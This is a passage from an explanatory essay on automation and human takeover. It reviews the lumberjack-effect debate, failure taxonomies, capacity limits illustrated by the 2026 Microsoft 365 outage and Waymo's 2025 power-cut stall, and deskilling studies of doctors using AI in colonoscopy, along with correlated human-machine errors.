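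When the aids were gone, the students diagnosed faults as accurately as they had in the first block, and faster. But while the time oxygen stayed out of range fell considerably for the two groups that had carried out repairs themselves, it rose slightly for the group whose aid had made the repairs for them. Manzey and colleagues call the evidence for this effect weak, although the difference was significant at the 5 per cent level.

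In this experiment, students whose aid had told them what to do recovered as well as students whose aid had only diagnosed the fault, so the results do not support a boundary between analysing and choosing. Recovery was worse when the machine had also carried out the action. This may be because the other two groups had spent three more blocks practising manual control, which is a simpler explanation than lost awareness.

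In the fourth block, each aid kept running but misdiagnosed one extra fault. Between 36 and 50 per cent of the students in each group accepted the wrong diagnosis, with no significant difference between the aids. Of the 14 students working by hand, 13 diagnosed the fault correctly. Students therefore did worse with an aid than without one, but a higher degree of automation did not make the failure worse.

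Other experiments have given conflicting results about where the danger lies. Manzey and colleagues describe one in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. One aid told them whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially if the aid gave recommendations. This supports the proposed boundary, but the aids failed by giving wrong information rather than by ceasing to work.

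An earlier experiment with the life-support task found the opposite of the lumberjack effect. Students whose aid would carry out a repair unless they vetoed it coped better after the aid failed than students whose aid only recommended repairs. The veto group had spent more time checking the diagnoses, perhaps because they knew the aid was about to act. But they had a fixed amount of time to veto a repair, so the groups were not under equal time pressure.

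### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Most participants in these experiments were students who had trained for a few hours. In 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that designers of power stations and aircraft could not rely on such evidence. By their count, only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. More automation improved routine performance in one of these four, worsened it in another and made no significant difference in the other two.

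Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a return to manual work. The 20 controllers tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14). The meta-analysis treated every such result as a tie, so it recorded no effect, although an experiment this small can easily miss a real one.

Students may be adequate substitutes for expert operators for some purposes. *Novices as Models of Expert Operators* reanalyses three studies for the US nuclear regulator, including one with 71 students and one with 18 expert operators, and argues that novices can stand in for experts. But those studies compared workload, and a student may find a task about as demanding as an expert does yet be less able to recover it when the automation fails.

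Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested licensed operators in a simulator of a whole nuclear plant. Eight crews of three followed operating procedures with a computerised system. Each crew worked once by hand and once with each of three increasingly automated versions.

Every scenario began with a test of the system that relieves excess pressure, in which the crew opened and closed 16 small control valves over about half an hour. One control valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The crew could fix this by closing another valve in the same line. A new disturbance, such as a leak or a pump failure, then made the plant use the relief system again. If the crew did not close the line quickly, the reactor could lose coolant and its temperature could drop rapidly. Later, the reactor shut down automatically,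 and the crew faced the same problem a third time.

More automation had no significant effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with the fault. Situation awareness rose with automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls. The researchers measured situation awareness after each scenario by asking operators how important eight readings had been and comparing their answers with those of experts. The degree of automation accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in this score.

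### The valve that failed

Wickens and colleagues replied that the automation had never failed. A valve in the plant broke, but the system guiding the crew through its procedures kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself stops working or gives wrong advice. While the automation works, a higher degree of it might well make a broken valve easier to handle.

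The sceptics answered that the fault had stopped the automation too, because the stuck valve prevented a condition required for the next step in the procedure. One of their harshest critics accepted that many real failures are like this. Even so, the crews did not have to take over all of the system's work mid-task, and nothing suggests that it misled them about the valve. The experiment is a good test of whether automated procedures help or hinder a crew when the plant breaks down, but it does not show what would happen if the procedures themselves became unavailable.

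The reply made four other criticisms:

- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine and failure performance.
- The awareness score tested whether operators knew which readings mattered. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The operators themselves reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased, and the sceptics gave this too little weight.
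- Eight crews might be too few to reveal a real difference in performance.

The lack of a routine performance measure is a serious gap, and an earlier paper by the sceptics, Jamieson and Skraaning, makes it look worse. They listed the performance result under routine performance in a table that included early results from the simulator. Two years later, they presented it as a test of performance under failure. The same result cannot establish what happened to both routine performance and performance under failure, so it cannot test the trade-off between them.

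Their response, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), rejected all five criticisms and kept the warning to designers. To answer the criticism about the number of crews, they added data from two more scenarios and still found no effect on response time (*p* = 0.78) or task performance (*p* = 0.70). They calculated that the larger analysis had a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for. This makes it less likely that they missed a large effect on handling the valve, but more data of the same kind cannot show how crews would manage without the automated procedures.

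They also accused their critics of a double standard, since the meta-analysis had accepted many kinds of indirect evidence of awareness. The complaint is fair, but it weakens the evidence on both sides. The simulator score may still measure something useful about an operator's understanding, even if it does not show whether the operator knew the plant's current state.

The sceptics suggested that the crews might have disliked the automation because it was unfamiliar. Experienced operators may also have noticed a risk that did not show up when eight crews performed reasonably well. Their complaints are a reason to run a harder test, but cannot show how it would turn out.

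Repeating the valve fault is also a problem, because a crew that had met a stuck valve in one scenario would hardly be surprised by one in the next. Crews still differed widely in whether and when they found the solution, so the task had not become trivial. But a second experiment by Manzey and colleagues found that seeing an aid fail affected people more than seeing it work reliably. Crews may therefore respond quite differently to the first failure they meet than to the fourth.

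### What counts as an automation failure

The argument over the valve led to a wider dispute in 2024. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had defined failure either too narrowly or too broadly. They proposed three groups of failures:

1. Elementary failures, in which part of the automation breaks, perhaps because it loses power or contains a programming error.
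2. Systemic failures, in which the automation works as designed but something connected to it goes wrong. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, for example, a faulty sensor fed wrong data to flight control software.
3. Breakdowns in interaction, in which people cannot tell what the automation is doing, perhaps because it has entered a hidden mode.

Fifteen commentaries followed. Van Paassen and colleagues (2024) proposed four categories and pointed out that operators care mainly about what the automation does for them, so any loss of that support looks like a failure to them. In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), Mumaw argued that specialists should concentrate on how well displays reveal the automation's state, whether it has failed or is working as designed. In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Chiou doubted that one definition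 could serve every purpose as researchers included more of the surrounding system.

A broader definition of failure would make experiments more realistic. One commentary found that only two of 164 studies of automated driving used a systemic failure. Another noted that laboratory failures usually occur at random, whereas pilots and military operators learn when their equipment is likely to perform poorly. Experiments that give people no way to anticipate a failure may exaggerate how badly experienced staff would cope.

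But a longer list of failures does not show which are worse. A critic of the new categories noted that nobody had shown people respond differently to each. Skraaning and Jamieson agreed that this evidence was missing and said they were testing systemic failures in nuclear simulators.

Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* describes an experiment that provides some evidence that the type of failure matters. Teams of three operated a simulated drone to take reconnaissance photographs. One member was supposedly an AI but was really a person following the experimenters' instructions. When a display stopped showing location information, the two real participants worked around it by telling each other what they knew. When the supposed AI misunderstood a request, they had to keep repeating the request until it complied. Many teams gave up and missed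 the photograph. Some participants assumed the mistake was their own because they thought an AI should know the task better than they did.

The experiment did not compare degrees of automation, and because a person played the AI, it shows only how people treat a machine they believe to be intelligent. But it suggests that replacing a broken tool may be easier than working with a teammate that is still active but wrong. If so, an experiment that only switches an AI system off could underestimate the damage its failures do.

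### How much of the effect survives

The improvement in routine performance is the best-supported part of the lumberjack effect. There is also reasonable evidence that more automation can make it harder to return to manual work, but it comes from few experiments, most of them with students. The meta-analysis did not establish that this problem begins when machines start choosing actions, and in the experiment described above it began when the machine carried them out.

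The support system kept working in the nuclear simulator study, so the study does not refute the effect, but it does count against the assumption that more automation always leaves people worse off when something breaks. An aid that does not depend on the failed part may be most useful during the failure. A designer therefore needs to know which faults would also disable or mislead the aid, as well as how much of the task it performs.

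Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures for nuclear plants and found that more automation improved performance and reduced mental workload but lowered situation awareness. This agrees with the meta-analysis but contradicts the simulator study, which measured awareness differently. Hall and colleagues (2023) found some performance benefits from computerised procedures that displayed plant readings but had no controls. Giving operators information without taking over their actions may therefore provide part of automation's benefit in routine operation, but this result does not show how they would cope if the display failed.

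Defenders of the lumberjack effect also point to real accidents. One analysis of 26 aviation accidents and incidents linked to automation found that 58 per cent involved people who had lost track of the situation while the automation was in control. These cases show that the problem also occurs outside laboratory studies of students. But because they leave out flights on which crews recovered and nobody investigated, they cannot show whether the problem becomes more common or more severe as automation increases.

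A single scale of automation may also be too crude for real equipment. Jamieson and Skraaning report that several airlines gave up rigid levels of cockpit automation because pilots use the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in many combinations. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found such levels useful, and nobody said yes. Designers can still compare two versions of a machine, as the experiments did, without assuming that one scale fits every machine.

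Even a designer who accepts the trade-off cannot use tau to decide how much to automate. The break-even rule needs the sizes of the hourly routine gain, *G*, and the hourly loss during a failure, *L*. If *G* is 2 and *L* is 4, a further step of automation is worthwhile unless the machine is failing more than a third of the time. If *L* is 400, the step is no longer worthwhile once the machine is failing more than about 0.5 per cent of the time. The meta-analysis would be consistent with either value of *L*, because it recorded which machine did better but not by how much.

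## Can people take over when the machine stops?

The hourly loss during a failure depends largely on whether anybody can do the machine's work. Someone taking over must know that the machine has failed and have time to act, the skill to do the job unaided, and enough capacity for the extra work. Laboratory experiments on degrees of automation provide little evidence about capacity, because they mostly use tasks small enough for one person to do by hand. In a busy control room, a failed machine may leave more work than the people there can do, however skilled they are.

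### Capacity among machines

The simplest case is a pool of machines that share work. Suppose *k* identical units are each busy for a share *ρ* of the time, so that together they carry a load of *kρ*. If *j* of them fail, the other *k* − *j* divide the same load, and each has to be busy for a share *kρ*/(*k* − *j*). They can keep up only if this is no more than 1, which means that

*ρ* ≤ (*k* − *j*)/*k*.

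If ten units each run at 95 per cent of capacity, the system cannot lose even one, because the other nine would each have to run at about 106 per cent.

| Units in the pool | Highest safe utilisation if one may fail | If two may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |
| 50 | 98% | 96% |

These limits are generous, because if a pool runs right at its limit, the units that survive a failure are fully busy and queues grow without end. To keep the surviving units at most 90 per cent busy, an operator has to multiply the limit by 0.9, which gives 81 per cent for ten units and one failure.

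Large pools seem to need very little reserve, but only if their units fail one at a time. If a single cause stops a tenth of the units, the rest can carry the full load only if the pool was running at 90 per cent of capacity or less, whatever its size. Overload can also make units fail. If one unit stops in a pool of ten running at 95 per cent, and the overload stops another, the remaining eight would have to run at 119 per cent of capacity, and the whole pool may soon fail.

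A chain of failures like this disrupted Microsoft 365, the company's email and office service, on 12 and 13 November 2026. Users' requests pass through a gateway, a pool of servers that directs them to the right service. Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* quotes Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna's explanation. A software fix that the company began rolling out in July contained a defect that made servers stop responding under certain loads. About 15 hours before the outage, the chat and meeting service Teams moved its traffic from another gateway to this one. Nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was out of service because of an unrelated problem.

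Microsoft's servers began to stop responding at the daily peak of American traffic. The traffic system sent their users to other servers, which then ran into the same defect. In less than two hours, more than 80 per cent of the servers in North America were unresponsive, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which covers the company's final report. When 80 per cent of a pool of servers stops and demand stays the same, each remaining server faces five times its usual load.

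The load-sharing rule explains how the failure spread but not how it began. According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Lamanna said the gateway had enough headroom that the missing 14 per cent did no harm on its own. But the defect had also lowered the load each server could bear. Microsoft's load tests missed this because they mostly used weaker machines, on which the defect was milder. A reserve that seems sufficient may be too small if nobody has tested how much load each unit can carry.

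Redundancy both limited the outage and made it worse. Teams mostly kept working because it could move off the faulty gateway, while the email service, Exchange Online, could not. But the earlier transfer of Teams traffic and the automatic redirection of users had added to the load, although both measures normally keep the service running. When engineers restarted servers, the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reported that the disruption lasted almost 24 hours.

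Lamanna said in a statement that the outage was "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents" (ABP Live, *Microsoft Says Network Upgrade Glitch Caused Outlook, Teams Outage*, 2026). People were the final fallback. Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* reports that British health service staff went back to paper records and a judge in Manchester sent jurors home.

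### Capacity among people

Software can spread a failed server's work across a whole pool, but when an air traffic controller's tools fail, most of the tools' work falls on that controller. Edwards and Lee see a particular danger in automation meant to increase traffic, because a sector, the airspace one controller looks after, may then hold more aircraft than the controller could manage alone.

Suppose that a sector holds *N* aircraft when the automation fails, that the controller can handle *M* by hand, and that one aircraft leaves every *h* minutes. If no more aircraft enter, the controller is overloaded for

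(*N* − *M*)*h* minutes.

With 30 aircraft, a manual limit of 15 and one departure every two minutes, the overload lasts 30 minutes. If managers decide that a controller can cope with an overload of at most *t* minutes, they have to keep traffic at or below

*N* = *M* + *t*/*h*.

For a ten-minute overload, that gives 15 + 5 = 20 aircraft. Shortening the overload on a rare bad day from 30 minutes to ten therefore means handling a third less traffic on every ordinary day.

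Even 20 may be too many, because the calculation assumes that aircraft leave the sector at the same rate however many it holds. If each flight instead takes an hour to cross, fewer aircraft leave per minute when traffic is lighter, and the number takes 15 minutes to fall from 20 to 15. Keeping the overload to ten minutes would then limit the sector to 18 aircraft.

Stopping the inflow also takes time. If aircraft keep arriving for the first five minutes, replacing those that leave, the overload with 30 aircraft lasts 35 minutes. A halt on departures like the FAA's in November does not stop the inflow immediately, because flights already in the air still have to cross other sectors to land.

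For *Designing Graceful Degradation into Complex Systems*, Edwards and Lee (2018) interviewed 12 retired air traffic controllers in California about what had caused bad days at work and how they had dealt with them. When a tool failed, the controllers became more cautious, increased the gaps between aircraft, borrowed neighbouring airspace and tried to clear the sector quickly. These strategies all gain time or space, which are both scarcer when automation has allowed more aircraft into the sector.

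One controller was handling 17 or 18 flights in poor weather when maintenance staff took the radar out of service. The controller "just barely had the picture" and believed they would have lost it if they had looked away. The controllers also told Edwards and Lee that problems compound, so someone who can handle one or two may suddenly lose control of everything when another arrives. These are memories rather than measurements, from people who had worked by hand for decades. They suggest that a manual limit is less fixed than the formula assumes, because it depends on the weather and on what else has gone wrong.

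The problem is different when a small team helps many machines, because many of them may need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a junction with dark traffic lights as an all-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage produced a "concentrated spike" in requests. Staff could not answer them all promptly, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually suspended the service.

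Sharing staff among many cars is efficient when the cars need help at different times, for the same reason that a large hospital unit needs proportionally fewer spare beds than a small one. During a power cut, many cars need help at once. In an invented example, 1,000 cars each request help once in every 100 minutes of driving, and each request takes one staff member a minute to answer. The cars send about ten requests a minute, which a team of 15 can handle comfortably. During a power cut, each moving car requests help every ten minutes instead. The queue grows until 850 cars are stopped in the road, because the 150 still moving produce 15 requests a minute, which is all the team can answer.

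Waymo did not publish the number of requests, the size of its team or the waiting times, so outsiders cannot tell how close the real event came to this. The crossings show that many cars kept moving for at least part of the day. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, according to Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is hard for a support team that deals with each car separately.

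A stationary car is fail-safe for its passengers but can still obstruct an ambulance. Waymo said that its confirmation rule dated from early in its deployment and had worked in smaller power cuts. It decided to give the cars more information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Waymo thus dealt with the shortage of human capacity partly by automating more. That will help if the cars judge these junctions well, because one event can then cause fewer requests.

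### Notice

Many failures are less obvious than a blank screen. In 1993 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, which describes an experiment on how well people notice such failures.

The participants, who were not pilots, did three tasks at once on a computer that roughly imitated the work in a cockpit. They kept a drifting marker on target with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks, and oversaw an automatic system that watched the engine gauges. It was supposed to detect and correct abnormal readings, but it missed some, and the participants then had to respond themselves. For some participants, the system handled a constant share of the faults, either 87.5 or 56.25 per cent. For others, its reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

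In one experiment, people whose automation had constant reliability caught about 33 per cent of the faults it missed, compared with about 82 per cent for people whose automation varied in reliability. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the gauges, and they caught nearly all the faults the automation missed, whether or not its reliability varied.

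So the participants could see the faults when they looked. But when they had other work and the automation behaved predictably, they looked elsewhere. That is a sensible use of limited attention, and freeing people for other work is the reason organisations buy automation. When a manager gives a controller or a clerk new duties because software now does the old ones, the new duties take up the attention that would have caught the software's mistakes.

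Even the better automation in the experiment missed one fault in eight, while equipment in an operational control room may work for months without an error. A single failure after months of success would probably be harder to notice than the frequent failures in the laboratory, although trained operators may know better where to look.

Having too little to do may also be a problem. Edwards and Lee cite an analysis of 301 air traffic incident reports in which irregularities were most common at normal complexity and low or moderate workload. Controllers may spend most of their hours in those conditions, so quiet periods are not necessarily riskier per hour, but keeping workload low is not enough to prevent errors.

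Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. If a valve begins to leak, a control system may open another valve a little further to keep the pressure steady. The operator sees a normal pressure until the system can no longer compensate, and by then the fault is large. Bainbridge therefore thought that automatic equipment should fail obviously rather than degrade gracefully.

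There is a serious objection to judging graceful degradation by the machine alone. Equipment that gets worse in small, hidden steps may leave the human-machine system more brittle than equipment that stops with a loud alarm, because people start to respond later. The objection is much weaker if the machine makes each step visible, as a building does when its lights dim on backup power.

Even people who know that something has failed may not know what. In its early updates, Microsoft attributed the November outage to unusually high load. Its engineers later found that traffic had not risen and that some servers had dropped out, which shifted their load to the others. El Cronista dates that finding to 19:20 UTC, three hours after the outage began. The two problems look the same on any single server because either one overloads it.

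### Time

A person who has been watching a machine rather than doing its work cannot take over instantly. Edwards and Lee say that a controller first has to build a picture of the traffic, identify any conflicts and form a plan, most of which someone already controlling the traffic would have done. Bainbridge noted that operators in process plants used to come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Operators don't have that time when an automatic system stops during an emergency.

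A takeover succeeds only if a person can notice the problem, understand it and act before the system is beyond recovery. In the invented sector, a controller who needs five minutes to understand the traffic must handle 30 aircraft without a plan during that time, which is also when traffic is heaviest.

The crew of Air France flight 447 had much less time. On 1 June 2009 their Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode without their normal protection against a stall, a loss of lift when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. The captain was resting outside the cockpit. One of the two co-pilots took the controls and pulled the nose up, so the aircraft climbed and lost speed. Within a minute of the autopilot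 disconnecting, the stall warning was sounding continuously.

The crew never recognised that the aircraft had stalled. When its measured speed became very low, the computers rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which made the correct action seem like a mistake. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

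The disconnection was obvious, but the pilots didn't understand the situation and lacked the time to work it out. In Edwards and Lee's example, an autopilot hands over an aircraft that is probably already uncontrollable. Flight 447, however, was flying level when the autopilot stopped, and the crew could have kept it level by holding a suitable pitch and engine power until the airspeed readings returned about a minute later. The French accident investigators found that the co-pilots had no training in flying manually or dealing with unreliable airspeed readings at high altitude.

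Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar aircraft and kept control, so an abrupt handover need not end in disaster. Skill matters more when the handover is abrupt, because a practised pilot can hold the aircraft steady while working out what has happened.

### Skill: Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's main irony is that designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave those same people the tasks the designers could not automate. These usually include monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

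People lose manual skill when they do not use it, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring a machine may have lost the skill to run it by hand. Operators are most likely to have to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than routine work. They also lose their understanding of the process, because people acquire it by controlling the process and seeing the results. Bainbridge observed that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned by hand, and that later generations would not have this experience. The most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may therefore require the most spending on training.

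In the break-even rule, this means that the share of time spent in failure, *f*, and the loss per hour of failure, *L*, may not be independent. Suppose a better machine halves *f* from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but the operators get so little practice that *L* rises from 40 to 100. The average loss per hour of operation rises from 0.4 to 0.5, even though the machine spends half as much time in failure. If *L* rose only to 60, the average loss would fall to 0.3. The argument establishes that skill can fade, but experiments and records are needed to determine how quickly and by how much.

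There is a similar worry about software. During the Microsoft outage, Hindustan Times asked technology executives about "comprehension debt", which builds up when AI agents write code faster than engineers can understand it, leaving nobody who knows the system well enough to repair it. Microsoft later ruled out AI as a cause, so the outage is not evidence for the idea. Comprehension debt plausibly extends Bainbridge's point about later generations, but the executives offered no measurements of it.

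### Doctors who worked with AI

The best-known measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on or off. They compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, excluding the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived.

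| Period | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and cite an earlier experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI help.

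The bottom row of the table is puzzling because detection with the AI on was lower than before the AI arrived, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If AI improves detection and the patients were comparable, detection should have risen. Budzyń and colleagues propose that doctors had lost some of their ability, and that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison groups lose ability too. But something else may have reduced detection on all days in the later period.

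One possible explanation is that the clinics' work changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of similar length. Doctors may have seen patients with fewer adenomas, or examined patients more quickly. The researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether haste was responsible. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

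Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones, may explain part of the fall. Detection dropped most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, one of which fell from 39.7 to about 27.6 per cent.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that other measures did not fall significantly, which it finds hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is similar to the proportional fall in the detection rate and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.071). The number of advanced adenomas stayed almost the same, but these are so rare that the study could not have ruled out even a large change.

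Other doctors questioned whether a decline would matter. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, argued that doctors may practise detection less and put more effort into other tasks, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. They consider this "skill reallocation" harmful only if a hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is missing or wrong, which is when a person has to take over. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for better trials.

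### Later studies of skill loss

A larger trial in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

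| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 per cent to about 23 per cent, so the trial does not rule out a loss that would matter to patients. AI had not improved these doctors' results. They may have paid it little attention, in which case they would not have come to rely on it.

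The inexperienced doctors clearly benefited from AI while they had it. Their results afterwards are hard to interpret because they also gained experience between the first and last phases, which were about 17 months apart on average. Relying on AI could have cancelled some of the improvement that practice would have brought. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the AI had gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors get used to working without it. If so, the Polish design is closer to an outage. When a machine stops without warning, the people who were relying on it that morning may need to perform well within minutes, without weeks of practice first.

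Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues, who followed doctors for three years after AI arrived and found no decline in their detection without it. Ordinary learning over those years could again have hidden a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found better results later among doctors who had trained with AI, but the study looked back at the records of only six people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one.

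Randomised experiments outside medicine give stronger evidence of cause and effect, but over very short periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people on mathematics and reading comprehension. People who had AI help for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost it performed worse, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. That is too short a time for an established skill to decay, so the cause is probably missed practice or reduced effort. Reduced effort could harm a takeover as much as lost skill would, and it could affect experts whose knowledge is intact.

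*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles. Those who had chosen to use AI went on to solve 3.42 puzzle items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Participants chose whether to ask for help, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. People's results with AI also overestimated how well they later did alone, so an organisation that wants to know whether its staff can take over has to test them with the machine off.

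None of these studies tested how professionals who had relied on AI for years perform in a sudden outage. Together, they make it likely that unaided performance declines in some settings, but they do not support a general estimate of how much skill people lose or how fast. The evidence on experienced doctors is especially mixed.

Even a modest loss of skill would affect the other conditions, because a person who is out of practice works more slowly and can handle less at once. If lack of practice cut the controller's manual limit in the invented sector from 15 aircraft to 12, an outage with 30 aircraft would overload the controller for 36 minutes instead of 30. To keep the overload to ten minutes, managers would have to limit traffic to 17 aircraft instead of 20.

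## Do people and machines fail independently?

A controller or doctor who works beside a machine often checks its work as well as standing in when it fails. Checking works only if the person and the machine tend to make different errors, as the formula for two parts in parallel assumes. People and machines can make the same errors for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

### What correlation costs

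Suppose that one checker misses a share *p* of errors and a second checker misses a share *q*. An error gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, that happens with probability *pq*. In general the probability is

*pq* + *c*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

Here *c* is the correlation between their misses. It is zero if the misses are independent and positive if they tend to coincide.

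The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Each checker scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The chance that both miss is the average product of the two scores, which equals the product of their averages, *pq*, plus their covariance. The covariance is *c* times the product of the two standard deviations, √(*p*(1 − *p*)) and √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

Suppose software misses 10 per cent of faulty applications and an official misses 5 per cent. If their misses are independent, 0.5 per cent of faulty applications get past both. If the correlation *c* between their misses is 0.3, that share rises by about 2 percentage points to about 2.5 per cent, five times as many.

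Out of 1,000 faulty applications, the software misses 100. An official who catches 95 per cent of all faulty applications would catch 95 of those 100 if the official's misses were independent of the software's, but only about 75 if the correlation between their misses were 0.3. A manager who tests each checker separately will not notice the problem, because the official's overall catch rate is 95 per cent in both cases.

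Correlation between two checkers' misses increases the share of errors that both miss, and the proportional increase is largest when misses are rare. If each checker misses 1 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss one error in 10,000. With a correlation of only 0.1, both will miss about 11 in 10,000.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

Two checkers who never communicate can still tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose each checker misses 1 per cent of the easier half of errors and 19 per cent of the harder half, or 10 per cent overall. If their misses are independent within each half, 1.8 per cent of all errors get past both checkers, compared with 1 per cent if their misses were independent overall.

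Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having several programmers write the same program separately and choosing between the versions' outputs by vote. In the experiment, 27 students at two American universities worked separately from one specification, for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million inputs.

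Six of the programs never failed, and the average one failed on about 700 inputs in a million. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as we would expect if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

In a later analysis of the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that some programmers had made equivalent mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem, while others had made quite different mistakes that happened to show up on the same unusual inputs. Having separate teams write different code therefore does not guarantee that their programs will fail independently.

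A person and a machine may differ more than two student programmers do, because they may find different things hard. In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared which pictures people and image-recognition networks got wrong. Networks with different designs made very similar errors, but their errors overlapped with people's little more than chance would predict. Steyvers and colleagues showed the benefit of such differences in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), where combining a person's judgement with a network's was more accurate than combining two people's or two networks'. Both studies used image classifiers. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn mainly from human writing, so they may share more human misconceptions.

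### Following wrong advice

The picture studies recorded people's answers without showing them the machine's. In most workplaces, people see the machine's answer before deciding, and this can create a correlation between their errors and the machine's where there was none.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flight task, with or without an automated aid that monitored the gauges. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges contradicted the aid and the students knew the gauges were reliable.

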